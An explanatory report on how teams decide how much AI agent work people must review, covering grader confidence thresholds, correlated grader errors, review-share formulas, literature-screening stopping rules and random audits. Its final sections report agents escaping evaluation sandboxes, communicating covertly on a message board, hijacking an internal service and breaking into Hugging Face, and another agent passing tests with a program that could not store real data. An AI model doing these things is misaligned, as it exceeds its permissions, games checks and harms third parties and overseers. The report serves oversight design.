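In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung and colleagues have a grader skip cases where its confidence is low. A team can set the confidence threshold using outputs that people have already marked. If the grader's marks match people's on 80% of all outputs but on 95% of those where it is most confident, the team might accept only the confident marks and send the rest to a stronger model or a person. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* proposes a similar cascade, in which fixed rules handle the cases they can, a small model grades the uncertain ones, and a jury of models from different families grades those still unclear.

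Cases that a grader declines to mark still have to count towards the score. Suppose the grader marks 800 of 1,000 outputs and passes 90% of them, and people mark the other 200 and pass half. The overall pass rate is 82%, so using only the grader's marks would overstate it by 8 points. Dorner and colleagues warn that leaving out declined cases can also bias comparisons between agents if the share of declined cases depends on how good the agent is.

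Abstention doesn't catch confident mistakes, such as the high score Bousetouane's small grader gave to a customer-support agent, so people also have to label a random sample of the cases the grader accepted. If they agree with the grader on 95% of accepted cases, a sample of 100 would contain about five disagreements, enough to show what sort of mistake the threshold lets through.

### Why five graders are not five votes

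Teams often add more graders and average their marks. If k graders are equally noisy, and the correlation between any two graders' errors is r, their average is as precise as that of

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent graders. Five graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7 independent votes. Twenty are worth 1.9, and no number of them would be worth more than 2.

Correlated errors also make majority votes less accurate. If five independent graders are each wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If the five instead all give the same mark on a random half of the outputs, because they rely on the same cue, and mark the rest independently, the correlation between their errors is 0.5 and the majority is wrong 13% of the time.

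Combining graders does not remove an error they share. In Fiedler's biology case, Mistral Large was off by 17.5 points in its comparison of the two models, and a second grader, Gemma 4, was off by 16.3 in the same direction, so averaging them would leave an error of 16.9. Li's graders were also wrong in the same direction. In a follow-up with eight configurations of another coding agent, three graders tended to accept failed fixes more readily from stronger configurations, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 between ability and acceptance. Since no correlation can exceed 1, each grader's must have been above 0.8, and a vote among the three would still be more lenient towards stronger configurations.

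Ghanem cites a finding by Goel and colleagues that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, so the problem may be getting worse. Using graders from different companies helps only partly because, as Ghanem points out, the companies usually train on much of the same public data.

Agreement between graders can hide shared errors. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* compared the scores two Claude models gave to 259 responses. It calculated a reliability of 0.86 for one grader, which is the share of score variation explained by differences between the responses, and 0.92 for the average of two. The calculation used no human scores, so any mistake that both models made counted as agreement. To save money, the first round of grading had used only the beginning and end of long answers, typically about 6% of the text of a long report. The graders found 90% of these reports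 free of contradictions. When 20 reports were graded on their full text, only one passed that check. A third model reading the same extracts would probably have agreed with the first two.

A team that already has 200 human labels for prediction-powered inference can also use them to measure r, the correlation between graders' errors. It runs each candidate grader on the labeled outputs, subtracts the human marks from the grader's marks to get the errors, and calculates the correlation between them. If two graders' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the pair is worth 1.1 independent votes, and the money for the second grader would be better spent on more human labels or on a check that uses different evidence, such as running the code.

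## Setting the share of cases that go to a person

Even a team with a good grader has to decide what share of cases people will still review. The smallest share that meets the team's reliability target is the most direct measure of how much oversight the team can remove. The target is the fraction of all final results that must be correct, whether or not a person reviewed them.

### From a reliability target to a review share

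Let r be the review share, s the accuracy of the work nobody reviews, and a the success rate of human review, meaning the fraction of reviewed cases that are right once the reviewer has finished. Then

reliability = (1 − r) × s + r × a.

Suppose a team's agents get 70% of cases right and its target is 76%. If it picks cases for review at random, the unreviewed cases stay 70% right however many it reviews, so it can solve for the share:

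r = (target − s) ÷ (a − s).

If human review succeeds 90% of the time, r is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. If it succeeds 80% of the time, r is 0.06 ÷ 0.10, or 60%, so a ten-point drop in the reviewers' success rate doubles their workload. Reliability is a weighted average of s and a, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. If s is 70% and reviewers are right 75% of the time, the team will miss its target even if reviewers check every case.

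A useful confidence score lowers the review share because the team can send people the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose the agents get 300 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the team reviews the 150 cases with the lowest confidence, half of which are wrong. The other 850 cases contain 225 errors, so s rises from 70% to 73.5%. Those cases supply 625 correct results and the reviewers supply 135 (90% of 150), totaling 760. The team meets its target with a review share of 15% instead of 30%.

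This calculation assumes that people do as well on doubtful cases as on random ones. That is plausible if the reviewer works out each answer afresh, but less so if she only checks the agent's answer. Suppose she corrects two thirds of the agent's errors and introduces none. On random cases, where the agent is right 70% of the time, she finishes with 90% right. On doubtful cases, where the agent is right half the time, she finishes with 83% right, and the team has to review 18% of its cases instead of 15%. Good routing still helps, but a team that measures *a* on random cases will overestimate the saving.

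### A test on clinical audits

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to decide whether an agent is reliable enough to deploy. Most of the authors work at the data company Scale AI. They tested 16 systems on audits of patient records. One audit checks whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the record, applies the clinical standard, and gives a verdict of yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate" (the data are missing, or the case is medically ambiguous). It also states its confidence as a percentage. A verdict counts as right if it matches the reference verdict.

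For a target of 76%, the procedure was as follows:

1. Every system audited all 750 cases. The researchers split the cases at random into a development half and a held-out half, with 375 in each.
2. On the development half, they chose a confidence threshold for each system. Verdicts at or above it would stand, and a person would review the rest. They picked the threshold that needed the least review while keeping estimated reliability at 81% or more, five points above the target.
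3. They froze the threshold and applied it to the held-out half.
4. They calculated a 95% lower confidence bound, roughly the lowest reliability that the held-out results plausibly support. A system qualified only if this bound was at least 76%.

Claude Sonnet 5's threshold left 264 of the 375 held-out verdicts unreviewed, and 221 of those (83.7%) were right. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 79.5%. The other 111 cases would go to a clinician, but no clinician reviewed them in the study, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would succeed 90% of the time. The lower bound for all the cases together is therefore 0.704 × 0.795 + 0.296 × 0.90, or 82.6%, which was high enough for Sonnet 5 to qualify.

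Step 2 includes a five-point margin because a threshold that looks barely good enough on one set of cases often does worse on the next. The researchers repeated the procedure for 31 targets and all 16 systems, and 95% of the resulting policies qualified with the margin, compared with 46% without it.

The paper's main result is that two systems with almost the same accuracy needed different amounts of human review. On the development half, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% right and Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To qualify at 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of the held-out cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its errors. When one of its right verdicts and one of its wrong ones were picked at random, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% for chance.

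With random routing and the same margin, both systems would have needed people to review nearly half of the cases. Routing by confidence score therefore cut the review share by about 19 percentage points for Sonnet 5 and 9 for GPT-5.4.

The two systems differed more than the main result suggests. Going by the published breakdown by verdict, Sonnet 5 was right on 75.2% of the held-out cases before any review, and GPT-5.4 on 69.3%. This gap doesn't explain the different review shares, because the thresholds came from the other half of the cases, where the systems tied. But it does mean that a tie on 375 cases can be partly luck, and a team would have had a second reason to prefer Sonnet 5.

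| System | Accuracy alone, development half | Chance of ranking a right verdict above a wrong one | Review share at the 76% target | Lower bound on reliability | Lowest human success rate at which it qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 68% | 29.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 60% | 39.2% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 68% | 33.9% | 77.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 71% | 61.9% | 85.1% | 75.2% |
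| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 65% | 10.9% | 72.5% | None |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 56% | 100% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

A system with better confidence scores can still need more human review to meet the same target. Qwen-3.7-Plus matched MiniMax-M3 in accuracy and its confidence scores ranked its verdicts better, but it needed nearly twice as much review. The only usable thresholds are the confidence values a system outputs, and Qwen's next workable threshold was far stricter than the target required. Gemini-3.1-Pro produced only five different values and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person. Teams should therefore compare systems over a range of targets.

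The GLM-5.2 result shows why the held-out test matters. Estimated reliability was 76.2%, just above the target, with by far the smallest share of cases sent to reviewers. But the lower bound on reliability was 72.5%, below the target. Even perfect reviewers couldn't have raised it enough, because they would have seen only about one case in nine.

The assumed human success rate affects the results more than the choice between most of these systems. When Chatrath and colleagues lowered it from 90% to 80%, the mean review share across all targets and systems rose from 53.0% to 76.3%. The highest target that any system could meet while leaving some cases unreviewed fell to 77.5%. In 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target, people had to review every case.

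### Estimating the share from past records

Chatrath and colleagues needed an agent to test. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) use only the log of how a company's staff and software did the work, so they can estimate how much of it could be automated even if the company has no agent yet. Their data come from a multinational company's purchasing system and cover 251,734 purchases, with about 1.6 million recorded steps between the first request and the final payment.

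They describe each point in a purchase by the latest step, the type of item, whether the company must confirm delivery before paying, the sum involved, and whether a person or software acted. This gives 668 distinct situations. For each one, they count which steps came next. A decision goes to a person in any of three circumstances:

- The log has fewer than 50 examples of the situation.
- The next step varied too much in the past. They measure this by entropy, in bits, where 2 bits is the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely steps.
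- The situation typically involves a lot of money.

With a limit of 2 bits, 72.2% of decisions could go ahead without a person, but only 49.6% of purchases could run from start to finish without one. With a limit of 1.5 bits, the figures were 53.3% and 7.1%. Anyone reporting a review share therefore needs to specify whether it counts decisions or purchases. At the 1.5-bit limit, a company could truthfully report that people review fewer than half of decisions, even though they step in on more than nine in ten purchases.

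To test their estimates, Pal and Bhattacharya built a simple simulated agent from the earliest 80% of purchases and ran it on the latest 20%. In each situation, the agent either passed the decision to a person or took the most common next step. They counted a purchase as safely completed if every step the agent took matched what had actually happened. They then plotted safe completion against the number of human touches per purchase to show what a company would gain from each extra touch.

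| Entropy limit | Human touches per purchase | Safe completion, predicted | Safe completion, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| 2.0 bits | 2.26 | 40.4% | 49.6% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 35.4% | 45.2% |

The paper's main validation figure is for single steps, where predicted and actual accuracy differed by an average of 3.4 percentage points over a range of entropy limits. For whole purchases, the gap at the 2-bit limit was over nine points. The prediction multiplies the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent, but a purchase that has followed the routine path so far tends to stay on it. More purchases finished safely than predicted, so the error was on the cautious side here.

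The plot is also too optimistic because it counts every step that goes to a person as correct. If people were right 90% of the time at each of the 2.26 touches, safe completion would fall from 49.6% to roughly 39%. The agent also wasn't a language model, and its decisions were scored by whether they matched past practice, even if staff had always made a mistake or the agent found a better way of handling an invoice.

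### What would have to hold for research

Both papers study business workflows, where an organisation handles thousands of similar cases. Some research work also involves many similar cases, such as marking transcripts, checking logs or extracting numbers from papers. For other research work, a review share calculated this way could be badly wrong.

Setting a threshold requires a sample of cases for which someone can establish the right answer. The clinical audits had reference verdicts. The study in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents unpublished research questions had nothing comparable, and two expert verdicts on two papers are far too few for this. Higher accuracy targets also require larger samples. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of results are right, a team needs to check 59 results and find no errors, and to show with the same confidence that at least 99% are right,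 it needs to check 299.

Future cases also have to resemble past ones. Pal and Bhattacharya's rule sends any situation with fewer than 50 precedents to a person. This precaution makes sense for research too, but a new line of work has almost no precedents, so people would review nearly all of it.

It also has to be safe to wait until a case is finished before reviewing it. A wrong audit verdict affects one patient's audit, but a wrong result in a research loop can determine the next experiment. For a chain of five independent results to be entirely right 95% of the time, each result has to be right about 99% of the time. Changing the share of cases that people review can't achieve this if both the agents and the reviewers are right less often than that.

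A reviewer also can't always rescue a failed run by sending the agent back to an earlier point. Of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. Stepping in earlier might help more, but each intervention changes what the agent does next, so a team can't compare rules for when to step in by replaying saved runs. It has to run or simulate the agent under each rule. Chatrath and colleagues describe how to do this but leave the experiments to future work.

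### Literature screening, the longest record

Literature screening meets most of these conditions. To write a systematic review, researchers search databases for every study on a question, then read thousands of titles and abstracts to decide which studies might qualify. Lin and Yeh cite estimates that a traditional review takes about 1,100 person-hours and 67 weeks. Screening produces a yes-or-no answer for each abstract, and finished reviews supply the reference answers. Cochrane says it has used machine learning since 2016 to identify randomised trials.

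Researchers screening abstracts set a target for recall, the fraction of relevant studies that they find. A common target is 95%. Overall accuracy is a poor target. If 200 of 10,000 abstracts are relevant, a program that rejects all 10,000 is 98% accurate but finds none of the relevant studies.

The usual measure of the saving is work saved over sampling, which Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2006. A program ranks the abstracts by how likely they are to be relevant, and people read from the top until they have found 95% of the relevant ones. Then

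work saved at 95% recall = fraction of abstracts left unread − 5%.

The 5% is subtracted because someone reading in random order could also skip 5% of the abstracts and still expect to find 95% of the relevant studies. Suppose that the top 3,000 of the 10,000 abstracts contain 190 of the 200 relevant ones. People leave the other 7,000, or 70%, unread. Subtracting 5% gives a work saving of 65%, or 6,500 abstracts, which would take about 108 hours to read at a minute each.

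However, this calculation is only possible after someone has read everything, because they need to know that the total is 200 to know that 190 studies are 95% of it. In a new review, a team could stop after 3,000 abstracts without knowing whether it has found 95% of the relevant studies or 70%.

### Deciding when to stop reading

A simple rule is to stop screening after a long run of irrelevant abstracts, such as 100 in a row. But if one in 100 abstracts at that point in the ranking is still relevant, the next 100 will all be irrelevant 37% of the time by chance.

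Statistical stopping rules limit the risk of stopping too early. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen proposed one in 2020 that tests whether the unread pile could still contain too many relevant studies. A simplified version works like this:

1. The team reads the top 4,000 abstracts and finds 198 relevant ones. It doesn't know how many remain in the other 6,000.
2. If it has found less than 95% of the total, at least 11 must remain, because 198 is just under 95% of 209.
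3. It reads a random sample of about 1,430 of the remaining abstracts. If 11 relevant ones were left, a sample of this size would miss all of them only 5% of the time.
4. If the sample contains none, the team stops. If it contains one or more, the team keeps reading and tests again, using a correction for repeated tests.

The team has now read 5,430 abstracts and left 4,570 unread, far fewer than the 7,000 left unread in the retrospective calculation. Much of the difference arises because the team didn't know in advance which abstracts were relevant. The test can also fail when the team has done well. If only two relevant abstracts remain, the sample will contain at least one of them 42% of the time.

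The sample has to be random. If the team read the next 1,430 abstracts in the ranking instead, it would miss relevant studies that the program had placed further down. Garrison (2026) reports that this happens with current tools. GPT-5 and ASReview, a program designed for screening, could both rank abstracts for a variety of Cochrane reviews, but they did not rank highly some of the studies that the reviews had included. Garrison concludes that people still need to read every abstract. That is true if a review must find every relevant study. If the target is 95%, the review can miss a few low-ranked studies, provided that a random sample shows there are only a few.

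### The dispute over otto-SR

A language model can also accept or reject each abstract itself, instead of ranking the abstracts for people to read. The most ambitious claims are for otto-SR, the automated system that Lin and Yeh compared with their own. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports 96.7% recall at screening for the system and 81.7% for people. In the 12 Cochrane reviews it reproduced, the system also found a median of two eligible studies per review that the original authors had probably missed. If these figures are right, a person who screens after otto-SR could make the results worse overall.

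But these figures depend on who decides which studies were eligible. In the revised version, Cao and colleagues use the original reviews' decisions as the reference standard for screening. Suppose a review team included 40 studies and overlooked two, and a system finds 39 of the 40 and both of the others. Against the original list, the system's recall is 97.5%, the team's is 100%, and the two extra studies count as mistakes. Against a corrected list of 42, the system's recall is 97.6% and the team's is 95.2%, so the system now has the higher recall.

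Someone has to decide whether the extra studies on a corrected list are eligible. If that person looks only at studies the system found, the check can only make the system look better, because studies that both the system and the authors overlooked stay off the list. A fairer check would also have experts screen a random sample of the studies both rejected.

The human screeners' 81.7% is good evidence that screeners like these miss many studies on a published list, but it doesn't establish how experienced review teams perform. In a conference abstract, Cao describes the screeners as graduate-level. Some of their errors may have come from reading the eligibility rules differently from the original authors, who had written the rules and could discuss them with each other.

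Outsiders can't easily settle this because the developers had not publicly released otto-SR as of 2026, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*. The problem extends beyond otto-SR. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, including Cao, found that studies of such tools rarely reported safeguards that readers could verify.

Cochrane's editor-in-chief writes in *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews* that, in Cochrane's experience, current tools are "far from ready for mainstream adoption". In *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025), Cochrane and three other review organisations hold the people who write a review responsible for it, including the decision to use AI. This responsibility covers missed studies, but it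 does not determine how many abstracts a person should read.

The standard method has two people read each abstract independently, so a less risky way to save work is to replace one of them with a model. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues tested six models on 23 Cochrane reviews and concluded that models work best in parallel with human researchers. If a person and a model both screen every abstract, and any abstract that either selects goes forward, human reading halves. Suppose the person misses 10% of the relevant studies and the model misses 5%. Together they miss 0.5% if their misses are independent, and at most 5%, which happens if the person misses everything the model misses. The saving is smaller than otto-SR's developers hope, but recall can't fall below that of the better screener.

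### What a single review share can hide

A reliability target counts every error equally. Suppose an agent is 95% confident in a result that would waste 400 hours of work if wrong, and 60% confident in a chart that would take an hour to redraw. If its confidence is accurate, the expected loss is 20 hours for the result and 24 minutes for the chart. A 90% confidence threshold would send only the chart to a person. Chatrath and colleagues' method allows a separate limit on serious failures, but their clinical test didn't include one.

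An average can also hide a kind of case that agents often get wrong. Across the 16 systems in the clinical test, "yes" verdicts were right 86% of the time and "medically ambiguous" verdicts only 34%, but the systems' mean confidence fell only from 89% to 80%. When Chatrath and colleagues sent every indeterminate verdict to a person and applied a confidence threshold to the others, the mean review share was 48.9%, slightly lower than the 53.0% for confidence alone. They had expected that sending every indeterminate verdict would waste reviewers' time. A team should therefore check reliability for each important kind of case, and use what it knows about its agents' errors to decide which cases go to a person.

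The review share also depends on what counts as correct. In 21.9% of the clinical runs, the agent's investigation had a serious defect, sometimes even though the verdict was right. Counting those runs as failures raised the mean review share from 53.0% to 69.8%. For two of the Gemini systems, the share at the 76% target rose from about 38% to 100%. Research teams have good reason to use the stricter definition, because others may reuse the method as well as the answer.

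A review share that is right one month can be too low the next if the cases get harder. Suppose the agents get 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones right, and half the cases are hard, which gives the 70% accuracy in the first example. If hard cases grow to 70% of the total, the agents' accuracy falls to 62%. With random routing, a 30% review share and reviewers who still succeed 90% of the time, reliability drops from 76% to about 70%. The review share stays at 30% throughout, so monitoring it would not reveal the drop.

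The weakest number in these calculations is usually the human success rate, which neither Chatrath and colleagues nor Pal and Bhattacharya measured. The 90% in the clinical test may be right for experienced clinicians, but people in the Magentic-UI study correctly judged only 37 of 48 answers (77%) with the improved display. At that rate, even if reviewers fixed every error they noticed, the team in the first example would have to review 86% of its cases instead of 30%.

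A team can use seeded errors to measure the catch rate roughly instead of assuming it. In the earlier example, the engineers caught 50% of errors, with a plausible range of 32% to 68%. If they reviewed random cases from agents that are right 70% of the time, fixed every error they caught and introduced no new ones, they would need to review 40% of cases to reach a target of 76% correct. They would need to review 63% if their catch rate were 32%, and 29% if it were 68%. Until it has more data, a team that must meet its target should plan to review 63%.

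## Checking unreviewed work and restoring review when it worsens

A team uses past cases to decide what share of work to review, but the agents, tasks and reviewers can all change after it cuts review. More testing beforehand only partly solves this. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) describes an agent that made a data store six times faster and passed every correctness test. The tests used predictable values, and the agent's program regenerated them on demand instead of storing them, so it could not have returned a real user's data. The paper argues that checks before release can't generally rule out such gaps between a test and the real world. The team therefore has to keep checking the work it no longer reviews.

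### How many random checks a team needs

Suppose a fraction f of the unreviewed outputs contain an error, and a checker recognises a fraction c of the errors she sees. Each random check then has a probability f × c of revealing an error, and the chance that n checks reveal nothing is (1 − f × c)ⁿ. If the team wants a probability P of finding at least one error, that chance can be at most 1 − P. Solving for n gives

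n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − f × c),

where ln is the natural logarithm and the team rounds the answer up.

If 1% of outputs are wrong and the team wants a 95% chance of finding at least one error, it needs 299 checks by a checker who catches every error, or 598 by one who catches only half. If this second checker finds nothing in 299 checks, the error rate could plausibly still be as high as 2%.

In the running example, 150 routine code changes go through unread each week, and 2% of them are faulty. Suppose the two engineers spend ten of their 30 weekly readings on random unread changes, and they catch half of the faults in what they read. They need 299 checks for a 95% chance of catching at least one fault, which takes 30 weeks. If the fault rate jumps to 10%, they need only 59 checks, or six weeks, but about 90 faulty changes will go through in that time. A small random sample can reveal a sharp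 decline fairly soon but may miss a slight one for most of a year.

Bodkin and colleagues use the same calculation for comprehension audits, in which researchers explain their work to independent auditors. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because ln 0.01 ÷ ln 0.75 is just over 16. If only 5% would fail, the company needs 90 audits. Each audit takes about 45 auditor hours, so the total rises from roughly 770 hours to 4,050.

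These numbers are correct only if auditors recognise every failure. If they miss 30% of failures, the company needs 24 audits instead of 17. Failures must also be independent, but poor understanding may affect everything a team does. Suppose one team in four no longer understands its work, and the 17 audits cover only four teams. The chance that all four teams are sound is 0.75⁴, or 32%, so the audits have a 68% chance of finding a failure instead of 99%. Auditing 17 different teams would avoid this problem.

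### Rare errors and targeted samples

Random checks are a poor way to find rare, severe errors. If one output in 100,000 causes serious damage, even a perfect checker needs about 300,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding one. At ten minutes each, that would take 50,000 hours.

A team can find more errors per hour by reading outputs with a warning sign. Suppose 500 of 10,000 outputs come from runs in which an agent used an unfamiliar tool. Of those 500, 25 (5%) contain serious errors, as do 19 (0.2%) of the other 9,500. On average, checking 100 outputs at random would find less than one serious error, while checking 100 from the runs with the unfamiliar tool would find five.

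The higher yield makes the targeted sample misleading as a measure of overall quality. Its error rate is 5%, while the rate for all outputs is 0.44%. If the team adopts a broader warning sign next month, the rate in its sample may fall even though the agents have not improved. And however many suspicious outputs people read, they will never find the 19 errors that occur elsewhere. To estimate the overall rate, the team has to sample both groups and weight them by size:

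0.05 × 5% + 0.95 × 0.2% = 0.44%.

Bodkin and colleagues, whose audits combine both kinds of sample, point out that signs of risk matter more when failures are uncommon.

Neither sample is enough for errors that a team can't accept even once, because people read the output only after the harm has occurred. The team has to limit what the agents can access and run an automated check on every action before it takes effect. People can then spend their time testing that check with simulated attacks or seeded errors.

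### Learning from errors that escaped

When an error gets past every check, the team should record which check ought to have caught it, because that determines what the team has to fix. This record would add to the defect rates, severity and discovery times that Chan and colleagues include in their retrospectives. They would also keep a separate record of AI systems' attempts to subvert research, including unsuccessful attempts and how people detected them. Near misses like these can reveal a weak check before it leads to harm.

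Two cases at Anthropic show why checking matters. Its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations run by an outside organisation, because someone had left internet access open by mistake. The first incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman. Anthropic searched its transcripts for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its own on July 21. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company now asks evaluators to verify network settings before every evaluation, which should catch this mistake before an agent starts.

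In the other case, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Reading random chats might never have revealed the gap, because a harmless conversation looks the same whether or not a filter is running. A better check would be to send a known harmful request through every route each week and confirm that the filter blocks it.

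Retrospectives lag because errors take time to find. Suppose ten faulty changes escape every month, and people discover half of the remaining faults every three months. The team will know of about two faults in month-old work and nine in year-old work. It will appear to have improved a lot, although the number of faults has not changed. Comparing only the faults found within 30 days of each change removes this distortion, provided that people search equally hard each month. This comparison doesn't reveal faults that nobody has found yet, so the team still needs random checks.

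### Cutting review at one step

Suppose the team wants its engineers to stop reading changes to the scripts that plot its results. Agents make 20 such changes a week. The team could reduce review in stages:

1. For ten weeks, an engineer and an automated check both examine every change, and neither sees the other's verdict.
2. The team writes down how many faults it will accept, which results will restore review, and who will restore it.
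3. The engineer stops reading every plotting change, while review elsewhere stays the same. If the team cut several steps at once, it would struggle to tell which cut caused a later problem.
4. Each week, the engineer reads five random changes that the automated check approved. The number stays at five even when she is busy.
5. After 12 weeks, or 60 readings, the team decides whether to continue, restore review or try another step.

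Running both kinds of review on the same changes also gives a rough estimate of how many faults both miss. Suppose the automated check finds 12 faults in the 200 changes and the engineer finds 10, with 8 found by both, for a total of 14 different faults. The engineer found 8 of the check's 12, which suggests that she catches about two thirds of all faults. If so, the 10 she found imply a total of 15, so there is probably one fault that both missed. The automated check alone would have missed three faults, or about 1.5% of the changes. This estimate is too low if the engineer and the check tend to miss the same faults, so the team should also use seeded errors.

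The team can now decide how many faults should trigger a return to full review. If 1.5% of approved changes are faulty and the engineer catches two thirds of the faults, she will find a fault in about one of every 100 changes she reads. Suppose the team sets the trigger at three faults in 60 changes read.

| True share of approved changes with a fault | Chance of finding three or more in 60 readings |
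|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2% |
| 7.5% | 58% |
| 15% | 95% |

The trigger rarely fires by chance and would almost certainly catch a tenfold rise in faults, but it would miss a fivefold rise about four times in ten. Lowering the threshold to two faults would catch a fivefold rise 81% of the time but would also restore review unnecessarily 12% of the time. If the team can't accept either figure, it needs more than five readings a week.

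The team should restore review immediately after a severe fault, such as a chart that shows the opposite of an experiment's result, regardless of the count. The engineer should then read new changes before they take effect and go back through the earlier unread ones, which could number up to 180 after 12 weeks. The team should repeat the side-by-side run before cutting review again.

The team has to set these rules beforehand because people can nearly always find a reason to discount an unwelcome result. After a third fault, a manager with a deadline might argue that one was only cosmetic and another came from an unusual dataset. The manager might be right, but if the team decides which faults count after seeing them, the 2% and 95% in the table no longer apply.

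### Changes that void earlier evidence

Even a sample with no errors is weak evidence about an agent that has since changed. Hsu and colleagues propose that every statement about the reliability of a bank's agent should have an expiry date and a list of changes that void it. Their list includes a new kind of work, more consequential actions, a weaker control, and a new model or new agent software. A research team could adapt this list as follows.

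| Change | Why earlier results may not apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model or agent software | It may make different mistakes, or find ways around a test that the old one did not | The side-by-side run |
| New type of task | Nobody has measured the error or catch rates on it | The side-by-side run, for the new tasks only |
| New tool or permission | The same mistake can do more damage | The tests of what an agent can reach, and the triggers for severe errors |
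| New grader or grading instructions | It may pass more wrong outputs or fail more correct ones | Grading of outputs that people have already marked |
| New way for agents to communicate | One agent's error can spread to others | Tests of the whole group |
| Departure of an expert reviewer | The remaining reviewers may catch fewer errors | The seeded-error test |

Bodkin and colleagues suggest that when an expert leaves an important system, anyone who keeps building on that person's work should have to show within two months that they understand it.

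A list covers only the changes that somebody notices. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program that passes its tests and runs correctly until an update to other software leaves it with too little memory. Nobody would think to retest the program, because nobody changed it. This is a good reason to use an expiry date as well as a list. Hsu and colleagues mention the stricter option of revoking approval at regular intervals unless someone renews it.

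Frequent model changes can make the procedure impractical. A team that adopts a new model every two months would never finish a 12-week sample with the same model. It could change models less often or read more cases in the first weeks after each change. If it can do neither, it doesn't have the evidence to cut review at that step.

### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that its monitors of agents' reasoning did not run on these evaluations.

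The agents found ways to communicate and reach the internet, where they looked for answers to the test. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On July 20, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

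That was nine days after the attack began, but OpenAI's technical report shows that people had seen related problems since May.

| Date | What people at OpenAI found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the response in July were not aware of the message board or its significance |
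| June 27 | An alert led responders to the evaluation and to the agents' messages | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| July 5 | An outage led responders to an internal service that agents had taken over | They fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert revealed unusual activity in the same service | They began stopping the evaluations and traced the attack the next day |

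Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed and failed to act on, two problems that call for different improvements. More random checks might have revealed the messages sooner, but people had already found evidence of trouble three times before the attack. They had no rule, written in advance, that made forbidden internet access a reason to stop the run. The repairs in early July were not enough, because agents had found another way onto the internet by July 8.

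The evaluation's average score would not have revealed the agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents attacked partly because they believed the grader would check how they had obtained their answers. The grader did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

A targeted sample would have been more promising. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed. OpenAI worked this out afterwards, but it could have listed the unsolved tasks from earlier results and had people read the transcripts for those tasks first. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm that a task is solvable in principle before they give it to an agent.

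OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack. This is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how they would perform in the next incident, because during the investigation the company used what it had learned to make its monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour. To get stronger evidence, it would need to test the monitors on behaviour that their developers had not studied.

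### What OpenAI and Anthropic restored

On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that was mainly responsible. It now requires automated monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. The monitoring system pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On June 27, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a similar alert should stop the run unless someone can show that nothing is wrong. The change has people make more decisions about alerts, but they still don't read runs that the monitors don't flag.

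Before July, Anthropic generally checked only a sample of evaluation transcripts, automatically and after the fact. It has since added a live check that blocks an agent's attempt to escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also paused some of its riskier training tasks, and as of August 31, some of these were to stay paused until someone reviewed them manually.

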